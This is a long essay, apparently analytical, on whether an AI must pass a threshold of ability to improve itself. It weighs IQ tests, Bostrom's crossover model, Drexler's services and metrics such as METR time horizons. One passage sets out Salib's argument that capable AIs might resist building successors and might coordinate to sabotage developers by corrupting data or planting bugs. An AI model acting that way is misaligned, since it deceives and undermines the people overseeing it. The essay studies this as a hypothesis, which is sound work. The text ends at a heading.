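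Hall sets the epihuman stage relative to the size of the AI field, so the more people work on AI, the more capable a machine has to be to make a difference to the pace of progress. In 2007 Hall estimated that about a thousand top people were working on the core questions of AI. If there were ten thousand, an AI equal to a thousand of them would add only a tenth to the field's effort.

Hall also notes that useful work and self-improvement compete for an AI's time. An epihuman AI could earn perhaps $100 million a year from consulting and starting businesses, but not while it was working on its own design. Its owner would face the same choice as any company deciding how much profit to put back into research.

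### Can many ordinary minds do the work of scientists?

Hall's distinction between IQ 100 and IQ 140 depends on whether ordinary minds find the necessary ideas rarely or never. If an ordinary mind has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the idea that solves a research problem, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. With 50,000 attempts, it is over 99%. If an ordinary mind has no chance of finding the idea, more attempts will not help.

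Someone also has to recognize the good idea among thousands of bad ones. This is easy for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, and harder for a theory like Wegener's continental drift, which most geologists rejected for decades. AI research falls somewhere in between. A researcher can often train a small model and measure whether a change helped, but each test takes computing time, and a gain in a small model may not carry over to a large one.

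Yudkowsky takes a 1999 chess game as a sign that human groups combine their abilities badly. Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a World Team, in which about 5,000 people voted on a typical move with advice from several strong young players. The team played far better than its best members would have alone, according to Yudkowsky, but Kasparov still won after 62 moves. However, Kasparov was reading the team's public discussions during the game, which weakens this evidence.

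Machines could avoid some of the waste. Each person has to spend years learning to be a good chess player or chemist, even though others already have the skill, whereas a company can copy a trained AI as quickly as it can copy the files. But identical copies share the same blind spots, so their attempts are not independent, and the 63% in the example would be too high. Hall's scientific community works because its members have different biases. A thousand copies of one AI are more like one person with a lot of time, unless their developers deliberately make them differ.

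Extra time may be more useful than extra people. Yudkowsky's impression is that science changed no more from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970, even though the later period had many more scientists. This may be because discoveries build on one another and have to come in order. If so, a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human researcher has an advantage over a thousand researchers working for the same period, though it would lose much of that advantage in fields where researchers have to wait for a telescope or a particle accelerator. Yudkowsky finds it more plausible that the main problem is how people organize science, which would not necessarily hold back a single AI running on more hardware.

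This doesn't rule out Hall's threshold, but it makes a sharp threshold less likely for AI research. Much of that research is trying changes and measuring the results, which suits a system that is often wrong. Hall's argument is stronger for problems that need a new way of thinking, if ordinary minds have no chance of finding one.

### What the chimpanzee comparison can show

An enormous difference in results need not come from a sudden jump in ability. Imagine a species in which each generation adds one unit of knowledge and passes on a fraction *r* of everything it knows. Its knowledge levels off at 1/(1 − *r*) units:

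| Share of knowledge passed on | Knowledge eventually reached |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 units |
| 90% | 10 units |
| 99% | 100 units |
| 100% | no limit |

Members of the last two species would be almost impossible to tell apart, yet one would be stuck at 100 units and the other would go on learning forever. A gradual increase in the ability to pass on knowledge would therefore produce an abrupt change in the outcome.

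Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes the economist Robin Hanson's view that people beat other primates mainly by sharing culture, and that this ability plausibly has a threshold, so it needs only a modest difference in brains.

Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees that could transmit skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years, so sharing skills can't fully explain human ability. Because individual intelligence and communication depend on each other, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors crossed some thresholds, but doubts that all the important ones are in the past. People still can't copy a skill into someone else's head or rewrite their own brains.

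AI has already passed the threshold in the table, because programs copy knowledge without loss and language models start with much of what people have written down. If passing on knowledge was what separated humans from chimpanzees, the comparison gives no reason to expect another sharp step between an average person and a scientist. The comparison is also between species, which makes it poor evidence about differences among humans.

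### Critical complexity and the crossover point

Hall drew partly on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had looked for a threshold in complexity. In lectures from the late 1940s, published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann observed that a machine tool is usually more complicated than the things it makes. A line of machines building machines should therefore get simpler with each generation, but living things do not. Von Neumann proposed a machine with a general-purpose builder, a copier and a set of instructions. The builder follows the instructions to make a new machine, and the copier gives that machine its own copy of them. If the instructions also describe the builder and the copier, the new machine is as complex as its parent, and a change to the instructions can make it more complex. He concluded that a line of machines can grow more complex only if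 it starts above some critical complexity, and otherwise degenerates.

This is a very low threshold for intelligence. Bacteria are above it, and so is a computer program that can copy and edit its own files. Crossing it makes improvement possible but doesn't help in finding improvements, so bacteria have to rely on chance mutations and natural selection.

Yudkowsky uses natural selection to argue that a self-improving AI might need less intelligence than Hall thought. Evolution has no understanding, yet it produced human minds by trying roughly 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. An AI that searched more cleverly than evolution but less cleverly than a human computer scientist could compensate by trying more designs than any scientist could. It could also use each improvement immediately to search for the next, whereas the brain of *Homo erectus* did not help evolution find later mutations.

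Yudkowsky guesses that the threshold lies well above a program that only makes other programs run faster, and well below an AI with von Neumann's ability, running at high speed in many copies. If that AI could not build anything better than itself, people could not either. Hall's community of research scientists is close to this upper limit, so Hall and Yudkowsky disagree more about what is necessary than about what would be enough. Yudkowsky says the estimate comes mostly from ignorance. Yudkowsky also considers it possible that an AI would contribute little to its own design until it could do computer science about as well as people do, in which case human researchers would have to develop it to that point.

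Once a loop can sustain itself, its speed depends on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the total doubled every two minutes. If a small share of the neutrons had not arrived late, the same multiplication would have doubled the total every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that had to wait for new chip factories would improve much more slowly than one that could rewrite its software overnight.

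The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the turning point by who is doing the work. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sets the rate of improvement equal to optimization power, the effort and skill that go into improving a system, divided by recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement:

dI/dt = O/R

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* describes a "crossover" point at which much of the optimization power comes from the AI itself. From then on, making the system more intelligent also increases the power available for the next improvement.

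Suppose human researchers contribute 100 units of effort and the AI contributes 1. Doubling the AI's contribution raises the total from 101 to 102, an increase of about 1%, which is too small to notice. If the AI contributes 100, doubling its contribution raises the total from 200 to 300, and if it contributes 1,000, the total rises from 1,100 to 2,100. The effect of doubling therefore grows gradually, and when the AI does half of the work, the total effort is only twice what people would supply alone. The AI's share also depends on how many people do the research, so no particular level of intelligence marks the point where it does half of the work. The same AI might do most of the research in a company of three people and a small fraction of it in a large laboratory.

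Bostrom thought a fast or moderately fast takeoff likely, partly because recalcitrance would probably fall. A commenter on the same guide found the case weak, arguing that spare computing hardware and a store of unread text could each give an AI a quick boost only once, and that its developers would probably have used both already. Thorstad (2024) argues more broadly in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that leading philosophical arguments for runaway improvement rest on growth assumptions with too little support. Reaching the crossover would not guarantee runaway improvement, because if recalcitrance rises as fast as optimization power, progress will not speed up even when the AI does all the work.

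### Progress without a single mind that crosses a line

Hanson doubts that any one system will reach such a point far ahead of the rest. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), he and Yudkowsky argued over whether one small project could improve its AI fast enough to overtake the whole world. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson argues, among other things, that new overall designs have mattered only modestly in AI, that minds, like cities or economies, need a great deal of capable detail, and that a few geniuses do not account for most research progress. On this view, thousands of groups make small improvements and sell them to one another, and no single insight takes one system over a threshold.

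The passage lists fifteen brief claims. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post objected that the works Hanson cites support these claims much less strongly than the wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed. Gradual growth can still be fast. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson forecast an economy with human-level machines would double every month to every year.

Whether one AI project pulls far ahead of the others depends largely on whether improvements spread. China's economy grew faster than Australia's in the years before 2013 partly because China could adopt technology that others had already developed. Human ancestors pulled away from chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not adopt their genes. Yudkowsky expects AI projects to keep up with one another if many of them can trade what they learn, and one to pull away if a few secretive projects build incompatible systems. He thinks it more likely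 that one will pull away, mainly because very large returns would let a project make a lead of a few days permanent.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler moves further than Hanson from the idea of a single self-improving mind. His *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* (2019) describes AI research as a collection of tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code, preparing data and testing results, that specialized systems can take over one at a time. Each system makes the others easier to develop, so AI improves AI without any system having to understand or redesign itself. Together, the systems could eventually do anything a superintelligent machine could, though each would do only a limited job.

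This weakens Hall's requirement considerably. A service that finds better chip layouts doesn't need the general intelligence of a research scientist. But the tasks that no service can yet do may hold back the rest, and these could be the ones Hall thought required scientists, such as noticing that a whole line of research rests on a mistake. Drexler's account also allows for a threshold in the system as a whole, since a collection of services could pass Bostrom's crossover even if none of its parts did.

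Hall later described another feedback loop that doesn't require highly intelligent AI. In a 2016 comment on Muehlhauser's post, he recalled predicting that AI would start to work well enough for people to notice, and that money and talent would then pour in, as they did into aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in France. Better results would attract more money, which would produce better results. This loop works through investors and human researchers, so useful AI below the threshold can help bring the threshold closer long before AI can do research on its own.

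### Would a capable AI want to improve itself?

These arguments all concern ability, but *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that an AI able to improve itself might refuse to, because a more capable successor might have different goals and displace its creator. Many people fear advanced AI for the same reason.

Giving the successor the same training would not remove the danger. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal because that is how it earned its rewards. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more clips, but the original AI would see it as a rival for the metal it wants to bend.

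Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing this risk, improving AI, and aligning a successor, which means ensuring that the successor shares its goals. Of the six possible orders, Salib thinks this one is by far the most likely, because almost anyone can understand the risk, few people can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that gains the abilities in this order will see the danger before it can improve itself, and will wait until it can do so safely. Salib therefore predicts a plateau at roughly human level, "at least if the AIs have any say".

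An AI might still improve itself in ways that hardly threaten its goals, such as using faster chips, building narrow tools, or making temporary copies that it deletes after a task. Salib replies that copies may become competitors if each values only its own output, and that even a large increase in speed could change how a system behaves. But these methods are clearly less risky than training a new mind, and the gains could be large. Hall's thousandfold increase in speed, for example, would need no change to the program.

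The greater difficulty for the prediction is that people will keep improving AI whether or not AIs want them to. Salib suggests that capable AIs might cooperate to stop them by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. The AIs would have to be willing to sabotage their own developers and coordinate well enough to stop every competing laboratory. Salib also acknowledges that people could end the plateau by running millions of human-level AIs that work together, much like the community Hall had in mind. Salib explicitly excludes narrow tools that people use to improve AI, so the argument doesn't cover Drexler's services either.

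Salib reports that GPT-4 could already explain why an AI should fear a more capable successor. Yet language models help AI companies develop such successors when employees ask, so understanding the danger has not been enough to make them refuse. Salib could answer that these models lack firm goals of their own, or cannot yet improve AI without people.

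## What IQ tests can and cannot say about machines

Hall suggested that runaway self-improvement might begin at an IQ of 200, or at 140, the level Hall thought a research scientist needs. By April 2026, two AI models had scored 145 on an online IQ test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, according to Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026). Taken literally, these scores put both models above Hall's level for a research scientist, and a company could have run thousands of copies to form the community Hall required. Yet Anthropic wrote in June that AI still could not design and develop its own successor without people. Hall may have put the threshold in the wrong place, but it is also doubtful that a score of 145 means the same for a machine as for a person.

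### A rank among people

An IQ score ranks a person's intelligence relative to other people's, but doesn't measure how large the differences are. A person with an IQ of 140 is not 40% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100, and the difference in intelligence between scores of 100 and 120 may be larger or smaller than the difference between 120 and 140.

A threshold for self-improvement has to be an amount of ability rather than a rank among people, because designing a better AI is equally hard however many people can do it. Suppose better schooling improved everyone's test performance by the equivalent of 10 points. Publishers would reset the average to 100, and someone with the ability that used to earn 140 would now score 130. AI research would be just as hard, but the IQ it required would have fallen by 10 points.

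Because publishers fit IQ scores to a bell curve, anyone can calculate how rare a score should be. With a standard deviation of 15, an IQ of 140 is 40/15, or 2.67, standard deviations above the average of 100. About 0.38% of people, or one in 260, should score higher than that. The table gives the same calculation for other scores, with the expected number of such people in a random sample of 2,000 and in a world population of 8.3 billion.

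| IQ | People at or above it | Expected in a sample of 2,000 | Expected on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 46 | 190 million |
| 135 | 1 in 102 | 20 | 81 million |
| 140 | 1 in 261 | 8 | 32 million |
| 145 | 1 in 741 | 3 | 11 million |
| 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 0.06 | 260,000 |
| 200 | 1 in 76 billion | almost 0 | 0.1 |

The publisher's sample includes only eight people with an IQ of 140, and fewer in each age group. It includes nobody at 200, and probably still wouldn't if the publisher tested everyone alive. The formula can still produce a score of 200, but there is no group of people whose answers could show what that score looks like. *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* puts the limit of reliable scores at about 155, even with extended scoring on the widely used Wechsler tests.

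Any IQ test also has a top score, so it cannot distinguish a model that answers every question correctly from a far more capable one. IQ scores are therefore least informative at the capability levels where Hall and others expected self-improvement to take off.

### Skills that go together in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests. This pattern makes IQ tests useful for people, because an hour of puzzles can help predict how someone will do at things the puzzles don't cover.

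From the start, intelligence tests measured skills that were easy to score and went along with intelligence. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) describes how Alfred Binet and Theodore Simon looked for such skills so that Paris schools could find the children who needed extra help. Vocabulary is one example. Children who learn words quickly often learn physics quickly too, even though knowing many words does not make anyone good at physics.

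Hall's claim that research takes an IQ of about 140 depends on a correlation between IQ and research ability, since Hall concedes in a footnote that IQ tests do not measure innovation. The correlation is imperfect even in people. If it were 0.5, people with an IQ of 140 would average only 1.33 standard deviations above the mean in research ability, a level that about 9% of the population reaches. Many of them would be poor researchers, and some people with an IQ of 120 would be excellent ones. Scientists' high scores may also reflect selection as much as the demands of research, because universities admit students partly on exams that resemble IQ tests. If the correlation for machines were zero, a machine's IQ of 140 would be no evidence that it could do research.

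A machine can answer IQ test questions without having other abilities. In 1964 Thomas Evans wrote a program that could solve parts of intelligence tests (Ye, Jin and colleagues, *Large language model psychometrics*, 2025). In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of fewer than a thousand lines that scored close to the human average on several IQ tests. It had separate routines for common types of question, such as continuing a number series, and could do nothing else.

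Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, explain that an IQ test assumes the test-taker is not just a collection of methods for answering IQ questions, which is safe to assume about a person, or even an ape, but not about a computer. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, observes that when programmers build so much of their own knowledge into a system, testing the system largely tests the programmers. On that view, Deep Blue's research team beat Kasparov at chess, and the IQ scores that Sanghi and Dowe's program achieved in 2003 should be credited to Sanghi and Dowe.

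The 2003 result does not show that a language model's score is just as meaningless, because nobody programs a language model with a routine for number series. But someone still has to show that the score means something. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare evaluating AI with human tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. They argue that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop tests for AI instead.

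Their technical argument starts from a standard model of how people answer test questions:

X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>

Here X<sub>i</sub> is a person's score on question *i*, and ξ is the ability the test is meant to measure. The constant α<sub>i</sub> reflects how easy the question is, λ<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the ability affects the answer, and ε<sub>i</sub> covers everything else, such as luck. Psychologists estimate α and λ from the answers of a large group of people. They can fairly compare two groups' scores only if α and λ are the same in both, a condition they call *measurement invariance*.

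Repeating a long string of digits, for example, is hard for people, and those who do it well also tend to reason well, so λ is fairly large for people. A simple computer program can repeat the digits perfectly but cannot reason at all. For such programs λ is zero, so a correct answer raises the score without being evidence of reasoning ability.

Sühr and colleagues' most vivid example comes from personality tests, where people rate how well a statement describes them on a scale of 1 to 5. Test designers reverse some statements to catch people who agree with everything. If a model answers 4 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", its answers contradict each other. Because the second statement is reversed, its 4 is scored as a 2, and the average is 3. In one large human sample, the averages for different traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would appear to have a normal human personality.

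Professional exams raise the same problem. Sühr and colleagues warn that publicity about AI passing the bar exam encourages people to trust it as they would a lawyer. They mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that AI had made up. Bar examiners have little reason to test whether candidates invent cases, because people who know enough law to pass rarely do so by accident.

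Roitblat also argued that current and foreseeable models could not solve problems that needed a new insight and had no known answer. AI-written proofs of famous open problems, such as VP ≠ VNP, have since refuted that. The criticism of IQ tests stands, but the flaws of a test are not evidence that machines cannot do original work.

### Published and unpublished questions

Language models learn from internet text, which may include the questions on a public IQ test and discussions of the answers. A model can then reproduce an answer from that text instead of working it out. The website Tracking AI tries to detect this by giving models two tests, a public one from Mensa Norway and one of its own that it keeps offline. It sets the human average at 100 on both.

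OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. About one person in 120 scores 136 or higher, and about one in seven scores 116 or higher. Aigazine reports a smaller gap for Grok-4 Expert Mode, which scored 136 on the public test and 126 offline.

Memorized answers would explain these gaps, but so might a harder offline test. Setting the average score on each test to 100 corrects for a difference in difficulty only if similar groups of people took both. Giving both tests to the same few hundred people would show how much of the gaps is due to that difference.

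Practice can help a language model even when the test questions are kept offline. Roitblat cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice raises a student's score on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, by 115 points. A language model may have seen far more practice material than any student could get through in that time, which can give it an advantage over the people in the norm group on new puzzles of a familiar type.

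Leaked answers probably do not explain the whole rise in scores. In *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, Jaš (2025) found a steep increase over time using results from both online and offline tests. The models have become much better at this kind of puzzle. It is unclear whether a machine's score implies the same things about its other abilities as a person's score does, though people usually assume so when they compare the two. Dogra (2025), in *IQ of AI*, for instance, lists more than fifteen models under a headline that calls them smarter than the reader.

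In May 2026, VentureBeat reported on a new site, AI IQ, that estimates IQs for more than 50 models and places them on a bell curve. Some people in business found the charts much easier to follow than the usual benchmark results, while critics called the approach misleading. Both reactions are reasonable. The site may rank models correctly even if the IQs are wrong, and a correct ranking is enough for a buyer who wants to know which of two models is better at reasoning. It isn't enough to tell whether a model can replace a scientist with the same IQ, because for that the score has to mean the same thing for models as it does for people.

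A short set of puzzles is much narrower than the test a psychologist would give. The main professional tests cover several kinds of ability, partly because a single total score can hide a serious weakness.

### Scoring ten abilities separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to apply human intelligence testing to machines. It defines AGI as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory from a century of statistical work on human test results, and most modern IQ tests are based on it.

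Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10 points. A model earns points by doing tasks like those psychologists use to test people.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
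| Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed on simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Scoring a model on separate abilities is a considerable improvement on giving it an IQ score. The points depend on what the model can do, not on how it compares with other test-takers, so they would stay the same if people became cleverer. The separate scores also reveal weaknesses that a set of puzzles would miss. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that a doctor would take as a sign of brain damage in a person. Psychologists learned what a high IQ predicts by studying people who can form new memories, so those predictions may not hold for a model that can't.

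Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI companies hide such gaps with workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". A model that cannot form lasting memories can reread all the relevant documents every time, and a model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up. They regard this as inefficient and brittle, and expect it to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) instead propose testing the whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Counting the tools makes more sense for an employer, who needs the work done, but excluding them is better for predicting where a system will fail when its tools are not enough.

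The ten-part score still has a ceiling. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics in 2025, so a later model that proves famous open conjectures can score no higher in mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer the total as a threshold for usefulness or self-improvement. They say it does not directly predict automation, and they separately define "Recursive AI" as AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without people. They note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. For example, an AI could do excellent research on computer chips without a sense of rhythm, which is worth one point in their scheme.

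The most obvious weakness is that the points are added up. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could therefore score 90% with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalize low scores increasingly heavily. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Averaging over the whole family gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

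The geometric mean penalizes gaps, as intended, but the result depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas from breaking down, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using 1% instead would raise it to nearly 40%. Improving GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 30% would add only 3 points to the ordinary average but would lift the geometric mean to about 55%. Which average is right depends on how far strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Calculation can't settle that, and the answer probably differs between running a call center and designing an AI.

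Other critics question the ten categories themselves. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with taking their list from an established theory, which they cannot rewrite to reach the verdict they want. But they still had to choose how to adapt the human tests, how much weight to give each ability and how to treat memory aids. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they also left out six physical and sensory abilities in the original theory, such as smell and touch.

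*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that psychologists found these categories by seeing which skills go together in people, and that different skills may go together in machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* offers a little evidence that they do. It compared 19 models on five tests, adjusting for newer models being better at everything. After that adjustment, scores on school-level arithmetic problems correlated most closely with scores on writing code, while scores on competition mathematics correlated with scores on graduate-level science questions. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, put arithmetic and advanced mathematics in the same category. Nineteen models are too few to settle whether the human categories fit machines, but the result is enough to show that the fit needs checking.

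Burnell and colleagues say that earlier efforts, including this one, do not cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. Their list also has ten abilities, but it includes attention, social understanding and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). They would give private tests to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary-school education, then report what percentage of those people a system beats on each ability. Real data would then replace loose judgments about what an educated adult can do. But systems would once more be ranked against people, and the score of a system that beat everyone in the sample could again rise no further. The plan has no results yet because good tests do not exist for several of the abilities.

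The existing scores are also out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues' project page lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on the published figures in November 2026. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, objected that Huang had offered no evidence or definition. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Marcus then turned to a different list, ten requirements from a bet, some of which are closer to superintelligence.

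### The case for human tests

Some researchers have defended human tests as the right standard for machines. In 2003 Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed what they called Psychometric AI. In a passage that Legg and Hutter quote, they count an agent as intelligent if and only if it does very well on "all established, validated tests" of human intelligence. They later added tests of abilities such as artistic and literary creativity and mechanical ability.

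The word "all" is important in Psychometric AI's definition of intelligence. Sanghi and Dowe could write a routine for each common question type, but every further kind of test would have needed another routine. If a machine passes enough varied tests, general ability becomes a more plausible explanation than a huge stock of special tricks. Legg and Hutter reply that going beyond the standard tests brings back the original difficulty, because someone has to decide which tests to include. This is a fair objection to Psychometric AI as a definition of intelligence, but it does less to weaken the practical point that passing many different tests is better evidence than passing one.

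In 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged its makers to enter a computer for a new IQ test that he and other intelligence researchers would write. In the harder version, the programmers would not know what types of question to expect. A machine could not have memorized the answers to new questions, and a program like Sanghi and Dowe's would fail on unfamiliar types. The challenge therefore deals with two of the main complaints about IQ tests for machines, but it would still place the machine on a human scale without showing that its score predicts what a person's score predicts.

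Psychologists have also developed statistical methods that do not require human test-takers, such as factor analysis, which began with Spearman's work. Researchers can use it to check whether AI models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac did this for 591 models on 12 tests and found that a single factor explained about 66% of the variation. In the paper's own analysis of 19 models on five tests, the figure was 90%, compared with the 40–60% typical for people.

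This does not make AI models more "generally intelligent" than people. In a group of children aged five to fifteen, height, reading and arithmetic would all be correlated, because older children are ahead in all three. Newer AI models are likewise ahead of older ones in nearly everything. Removing the effect of release date lowered the 90% to 77%. Sühr and colleagues suggest that much of what remains may reflect the computing power used to train each model. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the common factor "achievement".

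The factor may also be weakening. On a set of four tests, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length. Four models are far too few for a firm conclusion. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports that after subtracting the factor from the five tests, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and treats this as further evidence of specialization beneath the common factor. But the subtraction leaves remainders that add up to about zero, so their correlations have to average about −0.25 even if no model specializes.

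If the general factor really is weakening, any single score will become a worse guide to what a model can do. A company could no longer assume that a model with better general scores would also be better at AI research, and would have to test that ability directly.

Another method, item response theory, puts test questions and test-takers on the same scale. Each question has a difficulty *b*, each model has an ability θ, and in the simplest version the chance of a correct answer is

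P = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher, and to 88% if it is two units higher. Statisticians estimate the abilities and difficulties together from a record of which models answered which questions correctly. Burnell and colleagues suggest this method for calculating scores in their scheme.

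Item response theory avoids two of the faults of IQ. A model's ability score, θ, does not depend on how many people could match it, and the scale has no fixed top, because researchers can add harder questions as long as some of the same models answer both the old questions and the new ones. Researchers cannot use the score to tell whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out. Test answers also contain no information about how high θ must be before an AI can improve AI. To learn that, researchers would have to measure how well models with known scores do at AI research, and see whether the results change sharply at any point on the scale.

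## Measures proposed in place of IQ

A better measure than IQ for finding a self-improvement threshold would score each system independently of other test-takers, keep rising beyond the best human score, and measure the abilities that AI research needs. The third requirement is harder to meet than the other two. The main candidates measure how efficiently a system learns, how long a task it can finish, its combined score on dozens of benchmarks, or how well it predicts text.

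### Learning efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy almost any level of skill at a particular task with enough training data or hand-written rules. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, a system's score is the average, over the tasks it learns to do well enough, of

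difficulty of generalizing / (built-in knowledge + experience)

The numerator is large when a task differs greatly from anything the system has practiced, and the denominator is small when the system started with little knowledge and needed few examples. Ord describes this as capability per unit of input, and the inputs can also include the computing power used to train and run the system.

Suppose one system reaches 80% accuracy in an unfamiliar programming language after studying 1,000 examples, and another reaches 90% after studying a million. A skills test ranks the second higher, while Chollet's definition of intelligence as learning efficiency favors the first. An employer who already has a million examples would do better with the second system, but that system may be useless if only a thousand examples exist. Research often lacks examples because it aims at discoveries nobody has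 made yet, so learning efficiency probably matters more for self-improvement than for routine office work. But an inefficient learner could still do AI research if its developers could produce training data cheaply, for example by letting it run millions of small experiments.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the formal definition measures knowledge and experience by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce them, and no general method can find that length. Chollet's practical substitute is a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The percentage of correct answers is evidence of efficient learning only if the puzzles are unfamiliar and the solver has not practiced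 on thousands of similar ones.

The definition sets no threshold either. The ratio rises when a system does more or needs less, so a modest system that learns very quickly could outscore one that proves famous theorems after training on most of the internet. How much AI research a system can do depends on both what it has already learned and how fast it learns.

### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs an AI model on the same tasks. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's chance of success as the tasks get longer, measuring length by how long people take. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The method resembles item response theory, except that a task's difficulty is based on the time people take and not on other models' answers.

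AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. In a passage that Ftrain reposted, Anthropic explains that this figure measures how long the task would take a person. The model itself does not work for that long. In Anthropic's programming tool, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes, partly because Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

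METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that an update in early 2026 lowered the estimated doubling time for recent models to about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

The test's longest tasks take a person 16 hours, and METR says the current version cannot estimate longer horizons, as Ord notes. At the faster rate, the best models would go from 4 hours 50 minutes in November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, to 16 hours about six months later. The best models of December 2026 are therefore probably beyond the range that this version can measure.

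A 50% success rate is also too low for work that nobody checks. If a model is equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, which is a simplification, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes means a 13% chance of failure per hour. The longest task the model could finish with 99% reliability would then take a person about four minutes.

The time horizon is easier to interpret than an IQ, but it does not establish what length of task matters for self-improvement. One possible threshold is the ability to complete a month-long research project. At the recent rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, in just under a year. But a model that reached 160 hours on well-defined software tasks might still be unable to choose a promising research question. AI also may not need such a long horizon to speed up research, since a laboratory can divide a project into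 tasks that take a few hours each.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

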